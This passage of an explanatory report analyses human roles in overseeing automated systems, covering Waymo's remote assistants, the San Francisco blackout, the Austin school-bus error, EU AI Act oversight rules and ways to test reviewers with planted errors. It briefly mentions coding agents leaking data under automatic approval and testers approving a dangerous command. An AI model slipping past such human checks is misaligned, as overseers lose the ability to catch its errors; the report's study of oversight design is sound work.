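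If the driver misses the warning, a Level 3 car stops, so it is not left uncontrolled. How safe that is depends on where it stops. Suppose 100,000 cars each issue one takeover request a day, and 1 request in 1,000 gets no response. There would be 100 automatic stops a day. In a slow traffic jam, most of them would be a nuisance. On a motorway where other cars are travelling at 130 km/h, a car stopped in its lane could cause a serious crash.

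A manufacturer can reduce this danger by making the car better at reaching the hard shoulder. But if the car can always get there safely, even after a serious fault, it no longer needs a fallback driver and is close to Level 4. The manufacturer would then have paid for much of the technology of a driverless car while still selling one that needs a driver. Traffic-jam systems are cheaper to make safe, but customers have found them too limited.

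On current evidence, a ten-second warning and an automatic stop make Level 3 reasonable in slow motorway traffic with a driver who is awake. The case for 130 km/h is weaker, because a stopped car is more dangerous in fast traffic and the experiments provide little evidence about drivers who have been out of the loop for a long time. Cars approved under the UN regulation already record every transition demand, the reason for it and every minimum risk manoeuvre. Regulators could use those records to find out how often drivers fail to respond, but they would also need data on steering, braking and near misses to judge how well people drive after they take over.

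## Remote staff who help driverless cars: Waymo

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat must be able to stop safely on its own. But if it stops in a traffic lane, it blocks traffic, and a person may have to help it move on. Robotaxi companies therefore employ people whom the cars can contact.

Remote staff may do either of two jobs. In remote assistance, they give the vehicle information or advice while it keeps driving itself. In remote driving, they control its motion directly.

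In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these jobs their staff did, and how often. Interiano (2026) answered for the truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* on 17 February. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, replied the same day. The other five replied in March.

### One request, from question to answer

Waymo's letter describes what happens when a car asks for help:

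1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around. It may ask for advice even if its software could already handle the situation.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that type of question. Agents do not watch particular cars, but wait in a common pool.
3. The car stays in control of its own driving. In the "vast majority" of cases, it resolves the question before anybody answers.
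4. Otherwise, the agent looks at the scene and replies, perhaps by confirming a fact or suggesting a path. On average, the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds".
5. The car uses the answer or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.
6. The agent returns to the pool.

A separate team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. It also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a fast lane beside the shoulder, an agent can move it off the road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February that nobody had used this tool outside training.

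According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

The small number of agents does not prove that the cars rarely need help. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents working without pause could give 12,600 answers an hour. Waymo's cars together drive about 24,000 miles in that time, so the agents could give about one answer every two miles. The true rate is probably far lower, because agents also wait for requests and do other work, but the staffing figures alone can't show how much lower.

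### Transmission delay

An agent's thinking time matters much more than whether the agent is in the United States or Manila. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. At 35 mph, a car covers about 5 feet in the extra tenth of a second, but it could cover more than 500 feet if the agent needs ten seconds to understand the scene and reply.

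*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, expresses more concern about delay. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that hazards can arise within tenths of a second. Waymo replies that its cars never depend on an agent to avoid collisions. If that is true, a quarter-second delay is harmless. The report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

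### What the seven companies allow

The letters, with figures that some companies later gave Markey's staff, show how much the arrangements differ:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | Michigan | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
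| Nuro | Advise | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise; 2 mph tool for leaving a traffic lane | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Advise, suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

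Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets remote staff drive a car in service. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Tesla calls this a last resort that avoids waiting for somebody to come and move the car.

The speed limit makes a serious injury less likely but does not prevent crashes. In July 2025, a Tesla monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, and drove the car over the kerb and into a metal fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes this crash and another under remote control in January 2026. In a third crash, in Houston in May 2026, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road drove it into a tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

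Like Bainbridge's plant operators, Tesla's remote drivers take over only after the automation has failed. They also have to judge kerbs and slopes through cameras. At 10 mph, a picture that arrives 300 milliseconds late shows the car more than 4 feet behind its true position. Transmission delay therefore matters more for Tesla than for the others, but Tesla gave no figure for it.

### Why nobody will say how often staff help

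Markey asked how often cars requested help and how often a person's input changed the car's plan. All seven companies refused to say. May Mobility argued that its rate was changing too quickly and that companies counted differently, so the numbers could be misleading.

Waymo's first reason was that the data was a trade secret and would show competitors how its engineering was progressing and how it planned to expand. Its second was that the raw number of requests was not "material", because the cars resolve most of them before anyone answers.

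Waymo could address the second reason by publishing a better number, one that leaves out the requests its cars resolved alone and counts only those where a person's answer changed what the car did. Markey had also asked for this. The trade-secret argument is stronger against a breakdown by city and hour, which could reveal where the software performs poorly. A single yearly rate for the whole fleet would reveal much less. Waymo did say that requests per mile had fallen "materially", but outsiders can't check this without figures.

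Motional gave the most specific evidence of progress. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 only about 6% were. The mix of requests changed, but the total may have risen or fallen. Suppose Motional's cars made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed constant, the total would have fallen to about 11 by 2026. If they grew to 100, it would have risen to about 106.

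### Are the advisers drivers?

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that some remote assistants are drivers in a real sense, even though they have no steering wheel. If an assistant tells a car what colour a traffic light is, they have done part of the driving. Waymo told the Senate that such advice is "just one additional input" to the software. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a car's computer for decades.

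He suggests that a Waymo car might count as Level 2 for "a few tens of seconds" while it gets help, then return to Level 4. If so, regulators would have to ask whether the agent needs a driving licence, which country's law applies, and who is accountable for a mistake.

The comparison with Level 2 is imperfect because Waymo's agent, unlike a Level 2 driver, sees one scene briefly and cannot brake, while the car itself still monitors for pedestrians and other traffic. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025, and the auditors confirmed that the programme met the industry's definition of remote assistance. The audit doesn't address Koopman's objection, which is to where that definition draws the line.

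Under Baum and Laux's test, the agent's role depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. The agent is only an optional adviser if the car resolves its question alone, but is a gate if the car will not move until someone replies, since the answer then determines what the car does next. Koopman's description fits the second case much better than the first, so it makes more sense to classify each type of request than the agents as a group.

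### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases they first sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the cars "wait until their requests are addressed", so the agents acted as gates for these requests.

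The filing gives the sequence of events:

- From noon, traffic lights failed, but the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or bring them back.

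Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, so many must have stopped more than once. Some accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

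The delays still did harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called that line 31 times.

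Waymo at first refused to tell the state how many cars had stalled, again citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Waymo released the count three weeks later.

### A rule left over from early deployment

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced the requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", and after the blackout it was adapting them to its current scale.

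This gate was sensible while the fleet was small, because a wrong decision at a dark junction could kill someone and a short wait did little harm. The risk of a queue rose as the fleet grew. Waymo's account includes no exit criterion, such as a number of correct decisions after which the cars would no longer send requests.

The rule had worked in smaller outages. On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times, so a small pool of agents can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

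### How a queue of cars builds up

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the 70 agents and the rough size of the fleet in the area. Suppose each agent takes 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. There are 800 cars, and each drives for two minutes before it stops at a dark traffic signal and sends a request.

If an agent were always free, each car would send a request every 2 minutes 20 seconds, and the fleet would send 343 requests a minute. The agents can't keep up with that, so a queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the others send only 210 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer every 800 ÷ 210 = 3.8 minutes. It drives for 2 of those minutes and stands still for 1.8, almost half the time.

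In this situation, only 420 cars can be moving at once, however many are on the street. Adding cars only lengthens the queue:

| Situation | Share of time each car stands still |
|---|---|
| 800 cars, 70 agents, a request after 2 minutes of driving | 48% |
| Twice as many cars | 74% |
| Twice as many agents | 14% |
| A request only after 10 minutes of driving | 3% |

Reducing the number of questions works best here and does not require Waymo to find 70 trained people during an emergency.

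The real evening must have differed from this example. Waymo's cars crossed a little over 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if 7,000 of those crossings had come in the hour before the suspension, with one request each, the 70 agents in the example could have handled the resulting 117 requests a minute. Answers may have taken much longer than 20 seconds, or fewer agents may have been available for San Francisco. Cars may also have sent repeated requests from the same junction. Waymo has not published figures that would show which of these happened.

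The example also assumes that a car can move as soon as it has its answer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others that night. An agent who handles each car separately may clear a car to move while it is still blocked. Someone who can see the whole junction would have to decide which car should move first.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The company told city supervisors in March that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

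Fewer questions mean fewer chances for an agent to catch a mistake. To know whether that is safe, Waymo would need to count how often agents stopped the car from doing something wrong in past confirmations. If agents almost always approved the car's plan, the check added little except delay.

Supervisors also asked about the agents in the Philippines. A Waymo director replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. The queue calculation supports him, because the wait depends on how many agents are free and how long they take. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote operations.

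On 4 July 2026, over 30 more Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports a letter in which the mayor asked California to make companies prove that they can cope with large events. He could not require this himself because the state regulates robotaxis. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which covered a larger service area and a new vehicle.

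### The school bus in Austin

Answers came too late during the blackout. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different failure in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, when remote staff promptly gave a wrong answer.

Just before 8 am, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to wait. A Waymo car with no passengers, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

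The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had left the agent looking at an outdated picture. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain this error. The usual 150-millisecond delay to an American centre is also an unlikely cause, because the bus was standing still with its signals on. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see or why they answered as they did.

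In Austin, the car had correctly stopped, but it started moving again because of the agent's reply. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but that safeguard did not help here. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much harder for it to check the answer to a question its own software could not resolve.

The car could give the two answers different weight, because a mistaken "no" could kill a child, while a mistaken "yes" would only make the car wait briefly behind a bus. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any "no". If each agent wrongly said "no" once in 200 cases and their errors were independent, both would do so only once in 40,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both agents would see the same pictures and might misread them in the same way.

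Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software because of such incidents. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and that Waymo refused. Stopping during those hours would have been a decision for an overseer of the whole fleet, and would have prevented the January error whatever the agent said.

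The NTSB's March 2026 account is preliminary. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

### When the car does not ask

Remote assistance can help only if the car detects a problem. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering construction zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes the two incidents that led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

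Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles over the same problem. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May. Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July, and the November incidents happened despite the corrections.

*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

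The DMV's stated reasons, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, concern the cars' behaviour. They do not mention remote staff or indicate whether any car requested help. If a car treated the closed road as an ordinary one, nothing would have prompted it to request help, and no agent was watching to notice the mistake.

In that case, better remote staff would make little difference. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 hazards, and its cars detect 950 of them and request help. If agents answer 99% of these requests correctly, they make about 10 errors, while the cars drive into the 50 hazards they didn't detect. Perfect agents would cut the total number of errors from about 60 to 50, while halving the number of undetected hazards would cut it to about 35.

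Speed makes asking for help harder too. At 65 mph, a car travels about 950 feet in ten seconds, so advice that takes ten seconds may arrive after the car has passed the cones. Stopping to wait for an answer is also more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street.

Waymo could have people watch the cars continuously, but it would need far more than 70 people, and they would face the same long, uneventful shifts as safety drivers. Watching for patterns across the fleet requires fewer people. Once one car has entered a closed section, Waymo could automatically block that section for every other car and alert an overseer to investigate. This might have kept the second and third cars out of the closed section on US 101, if there was enough time between them.

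In November, the state DMV was the overseer, and its role was asynchronous correction. It imposed the ban six days after the first incident and will keep it until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### Rules for remote staff

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main ones, some of which take effect in stages:

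- Remote drivers and remote assistants must meet licensing, permit and training standards.
- Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- Local officials can declare an emergency zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
- Companies must report system failures, hard braking and cars that become immobilised.
- The DMV can restrict where a fleet drives, how fast, in what weather and with how many cars.

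A 2024 state law also includes the 30-second rule, with a deadline of 1 July 2026. The rule directly addresses the 53-minute wait. To meet it in a blackout, a company needs hotline staff who are not also handling requests from the cars.

Requiring an American licence would not have ruled out the error in Austin, since a licence holder can still misread a picture of a bus. A more relevant test would show agents recorded scenes, including some with faint or partly hidden signals, and measure how often they answer correctly under time pressure. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events and scores them on accuracy and speed, but it has not published the results.

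The DMV's list does not require companies to report how often staff help their cars. The Public Utilities Commission does collect data on stops of two minutes or more from which a car cannot continue without help, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports and released the blackout figures as an exception. The data also leave out requests that staff answer quickly. The exchange in Austin could have counted as a success by this measure, because the car requested help, received a reply and drove on.

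Markey's staff wrote their report when there were no federal standards for remote assistance. They called for clear safety benchmarks but did not propose a maximum delay or a minimum number of agents per car. A fixed ratio would be hard to justify, because the number of agents a fleet needs depends on how often its cars send requests for help. Regulators could instead require a company to show that its agents can keep up when a third of a city's traffic lights fail at once.

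## How to tell which role a person has, and what to measure

Waymo's agents can be advisers for one type of request and gates for another, even though their desk and job title stay the same. Six questions can distinguish the roles, and they need to be answered separately for each function of a system.

1. What happens if the person is absent? If no output takes effect, the person is a gate, or a stand-in if the software had no usable output of its own. If the system carries on, they are an overseer or a test supervisor. If it carries on only until it reaches a limit, they are the fallback person. If only the next version of the software would suffer, they are a labeller. Records from a night when nobody came to work are better evidence than an organisation chart.
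2. Who starts the intervention? Gates, fallback people and remote advisers usually receive a request, while overseers and test supervisors have to notice the problem themselves. If a system sends requests, somebody also has to look for the problems it fails to report.
3. How much time is there? Count from the moment the person could notice the problem to the last moment when acting would help. Compare this with the slowest responses on the busiest day, not with the average.
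4. Can the action be undone? If it can, a review afterwards may be enough. If it cannot, a person or an automatic check has to act beforehand.
5. What is the record of the intervention used for? If developers train the software on it, the person is also a labeller. If the company uses it to decide whether the system is ready, the system is still in a test, even if customers pay. If nobody uses it, the system will probably repeat its mistakes.
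6. What result would end the role? An exit criterion makes a role temporary. A law can keep a person in place however well the system performs. If nobody can name a result, the company has no basis for calling the role temporary.

Each row of this table applies the questions to one function in one of the eight cases:

| Case and role | If the person is absent | Who starts the intervention | Time available | Can the action be undone? | Use of the record | What would end the role |
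|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley's calendar study: stand-in | No reply appears | The participant, by typing | Seconds | Yes | Writing the language software | Few new words from new participants |
| Presto Voice, original version: stand-in | Nobody enters the order | The customer, by ordering | Seconds | Usually, until the kitchen makes the food | Left out of the reported automation rate | No condition in the SEC's findings |
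| Uber's test car in Tempe: test supervisor | The car drives on | The driver, by noticing | About two seconds | No | Finding faults in the software | Evidence that the car is safe without a driver |
| Utah renewals, first phase: gate | No renewal goes out | The AI, with every case | Enough to read the case | Yes, until the patient takes the drug | Deciding whether to start the next phase | 250 cases and state approval, with no pass mark in the contract |
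| Coding agent on automatic approval: overseer | The agent works on | The user or the agent | Seconds to minutes | Edits usually, leaked data never | Correcting the task | The user's own choice |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests: reviewer after the run | The run continues | The reviewer, afterwards | None, because the harm has happened | No | Measuring the model's abilities | The end of the evaluation |
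| Level 3 car: fallback person | The car drives to its limit, then stops | The car | Normally at least ten seconds | No | Logging requests and automatic stops | A car that can always stop safely alone |
| Waymo at dark traffic signals: gate | The car waits | The car | Seconds, before traffic builds up | No, once the car has crossed | Partly for training agents | No criterion in Waymo's account |

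Uber's operator had the most dangerous combination of answers: no request, almost no time and no way to undo the result.

### A customer-service chatbot

The same questions apply to systems outside the eight cases. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes a support chatbot that a software company built for its messaging platform. Two engineers kept diaries of the project. The first version drew its answers from the company's manuals, which often differed from how support staff solved problems. The engineers rebuilt the chatbot around human-written procedures. They also gave support staff a web page for updating topics, logging queries the chatbot could not resolve, and tracking gaps in its coverage.

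Suppose another company opens a similar chatbot to the public. The chatbot handles 10,000 chats a week and passes 800 of them to staff. It can also issue refunds, but an employee must approve any above $50.

If all the staff stayed home, the chatbot would still answer most customers, but the 800 difficult cases would wait and no large refund would go out. So staff are the fallback for difficult cases and the gate for large refunds. A supervisor who reads finished chats is an overseer who can correct only later chats. If employees typed some of the replies sent under the chatbot's name, they would be stand-ins for the chatbot in those replies.

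The chatbot hands over a case when it is unsure or the customer asks for a person. When it is confidently wrong, it doesn't hand over the case, and the customer may not know enough to object. A handover rate of 8% is weak evidence that the other 92% of chats went well. Suppose the supervisor checks 400 of the 9,200 chats that the chatbot finished alone in a week and finds wrong answers in 20. At that 5% rate, about 460 customers a week get a wrong answer that may go unnoticed.

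Customers may wait hours for a person when many need help at once. Five employees who can each take six cases an hour can easily handle the usual 13 or so. But if the payment system fails and 150 customers ask for a person within an hour, 120 are still waiting at the end of it. The staff then need four more hours to reach them all, even if nobody else asks.

The company can correct a wrong answer about opening hours with a message. A refund sent to the wrong person is harder to recover, and a customer who deletes files on the chatbot's advice may never get them back. The company therefore has reason to require human approval for large refunds and for instructions that destroy data, however accurate the chatbot is on average.

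An employee who logs an unresolved query is also a labeller, because the company uses the log to improve the chatbot. Staff need time to write these entries, or the log will be poorest for the busiest hours, when the chatbot is probably failing most.

The company could stop requiring human approval for refunds between $50 and $100 after a separate team has checked 600 of the chatbot's proposed refunds in that range and found them all correct. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 0.5%. Larger refunds would need their own test.

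### What to measure for each role

| Role | Measure of the person's work | Measure of the system without them |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | Share of cases that people complete, whoever employs them | Accuracy of the software on the same cases |
| Labeller | Accuracy on items with a known answer | Improvement on new data after training |
| Test supervisor | Share of staged faults caught after a long uneventful stretch | Crashes when a simulator replays each intervention without it |
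| Gate | Share of planted errors refused, and of correct outputs refused | Error rate of outputs before review |
| Overseer | Share of planted faults noticed, and time taken to stop the system | Rate of serious errors, including those that people stopped |
| Fallback person | Speed and quality of takeovers, including failures to respond | Harm when nobody takes over, and problems the system never reported |
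| Remote assistance | Accuracy of answers, and waiting time at peak load | Share of requests that the vehicle resolves correctly alone |

A test needs many planted errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100, the true rate is probably between about 60% and 78%. If they catch 14 of 20, it could be between about 48% and 85%. Waiting for real errors takes much longer. At an error rate of 2%, a company would need about 5,000 cases to collect 100 errors, and somebody other than the reviewer would have to find them.

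The company must intercept every planted error that the reviewer misses, before it reaches a customer or patient. It should also plant only a few. If 100 cases normally contain 2 errors and the company adds 10, the reviewer meets six times as many as usual and will probably look harder.

Some test errors should be in the information the reviewer sees, not just in the system's recommendation. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could reach the same judgement without the system from people whose judgement depends on what it shows them. A radiologist who reads a breast scan and the patient's history can disagree with the software's marks. A surgeon who sees the edge of a tumour only through an augmented-reality display has little to compare it with. If the display draws the edge in the wrong place, even an attentive surgeon may cut there. A hospital could test this by shifting the edge in a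 simulator and checking whether surgeons notice.

Measuring response time requires a drill. The chatbot's owner could send staff 150 practice cases in an hour and record the longest wait, the number of unanswered cases and the accuracy of the answers. An average taken over a quiet month would hide problems with all three.

### Why success with a person present is not enough

A system that performs well under supervision may perform badly alone. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that a person catches and corrects, and *s* the share of correct outputs that the person spoils. The combined error rate is:

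*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases, and the reviewer catches 70% of those errors but introduces errors into 0.1% of the correct outputs. The missed errors come to 0.6% of cases and the introduced errors to about 0.1%, so the final error rate is about 0.7%. Without the reviewer, it would be 2%, nearly three times as high.

The combined rate can't show how much the person contributes. In all three rows of this table, the reviewer spoils 0.1% of correct outputs:

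| Software's error rate | Errors caught | Combined error rate | Error rate without the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 2% | 70% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% | 88% | 0.7% | 5% |

A company that sees a steady 0.7% might therefore have poor software and an excellent reviewer, or better software and a careless reviewer. It could also have cut its software's error rate from 2% to 1% while the share of errors the reviewer caught fell from 70% to 40%, and noticed no change.

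Planted errors can separate the software's error rate from the reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer correctly changes 1.4% of outputs and catches 70% of planted errors, the software's error rate is about 1.4 ÷ 0.7, or 2%. The estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones.

By the same formula, a reviewer with a catch rate of 70% and a spoiling rate of 0.1% does more harm than good once the software's error rate falls below about 0.14%. If the reviewer catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer, the threshold is higher.

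Mistakes matter more when a system works in steps. Suppose an agent carries out 20 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. About 13% of tasks fail if 0.7% of steps contain an uncorrected mistake, and about 33% fail if 2% do.

Even the 2% is only a forecast, because conditions may change when the person leaves. Staff may have been sending the hardest cases elsewhere, or customers may give a chatbot less information than they gave a human. The strongest evidence comes from running the system without the person for a limited period, as in Kelley's last six sessions. Where that would be too dangerous, a company can score the software's outputs before anyone reviews them, or run a silent trial.

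### What European law requires

European Union law treats testing, live use and automated decisions separately. Only some of the rules were in force in December 2026:

| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions about people made entirely by automated means | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 60 | Real-world tests of high-risk AI before it goes on the market | 2 August 2026 |
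| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They also need a stop button or a similar control that halts the system in a safe state. Under the article, they should remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI, but knowing about it does not keep anyone attentive.

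Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has since updated. Systems already on the market come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except those meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without Article 14 applying.

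Article 60 already applies. It requires a written plan, which the Act defines as covering the test's aims, methods, scope and monitoring, but the definition does not include a pass mark (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*). Article 60 also limits a test to six months, with a possible extension. Article 2(8) excludes other research and testing before release from the Act (agora.eto.tech). That exemption makes sense only if a laboratory test stays in the laboratory, and Anthropic's test did not.

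The AI Act leaves some products, including cars and therefore robotaxis, mainly to their own safety laws. Article 14 therefore does not apply to robotaxis directly, though those laws should eventually include matching requirements. The new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests of these products, but a country that allows them must set up its own framework.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read this as requiring a person in the decision process. But the EU's highest court held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a company may fall under Article 22 even if a person handles the score later.

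### Does an approval count as oversight?

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is prepared for the role, can monitor the system consciously, and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that a company does not have oversight if it merely has somebody click "approve" to satisfy the law. Someone who approves everything unread meets none of the three conditions, even though no decision takes effect without them.

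They go further and argue that an overseer is by nature a switch, because oversight means watching a process from outside and stepping in when necessary, whereas a gate is part of the process itself. They conclude that a well-prepared switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the nominal gate that Article 22 appears to require.

Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, which supports the claim that approval alone is not enough. Baum and Laux also cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) in which algorithmic risk assessments changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse, even though the people formally had the final say.

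The stronger claim conflicts with Article 14. Under its fifth paragraph, when a system identifies someone from their face or other physical features, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration and border control. These people are gates, yet the European Commission's text lists their confirmation among the oversight measures.

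Baum and Laux could reply that they are proposing clearer categories, not interpreting the Act's terms. They also allow one person to be both gate and overseer. But a Utah doctor who reads every renewal carefully and rejects the unsafe ones is prepared, monitors the AI and reduces its risks. The doctor does all this as part of approving renewals, so it is hard to see what a second role would add.

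Approving outputs can be part of oversight, but an approval doesn't prove that the person is reading what they approve. Only a test, such as planting errors, can show whether they are.

### One person with two roles

Holding two roles can still cause problems. An employee who approves the chatbot's refunds keeps the queue moving and is also supposed to notice if the chatbot starts approving bad claims. But each refusal means more work and an unhappy customer. Baum and Laux accept that someone in this position knows the process well, but warn that they may have conflicts of interest and trust the system too much.

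Often nobody else is available to oversee the system, so they suggest two remedies. The company can add independent people at other levels, who look at patterns across many decisions. It can also show the employee where their decisions differ from an independent benchmark. For example, a second team could judge a random sample of refund requests without seeing what the chatbot or the employee decided.

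*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of levels into a general framework that separates a task from its oversight. In one example, software marks possible bleeding on head scans, and the radiologists who use the marks to reach a diagnosis are part of the task. A senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses is part of the oversight, as is a safety officer who watches for a decline in the software's accuracy.

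Oversight then has at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

The boundary between task and oversight is not always clear. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient, which they class as real-time oversight. If no report can go out without a radiologist, that correction is also part of the ordinary task. Asking what happens when the radiologist is absent shows which role applies.

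The framework also describes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can work. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

The earlier calculation shows why synergy is hard to achieve. If the reviewer alone would make errors in 1% of cases, the combined rate of 0.7% is lower than either the reviewer's or the software's. If the reviewer's own rate would be 0.5%, the company would do better without the software, even though the reviewer catches most of its errors. A company that measures only the catch rate would miss this. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who oversees what, but not yet evidence that organisations using it prevent more harm.

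### Three months of oversight work

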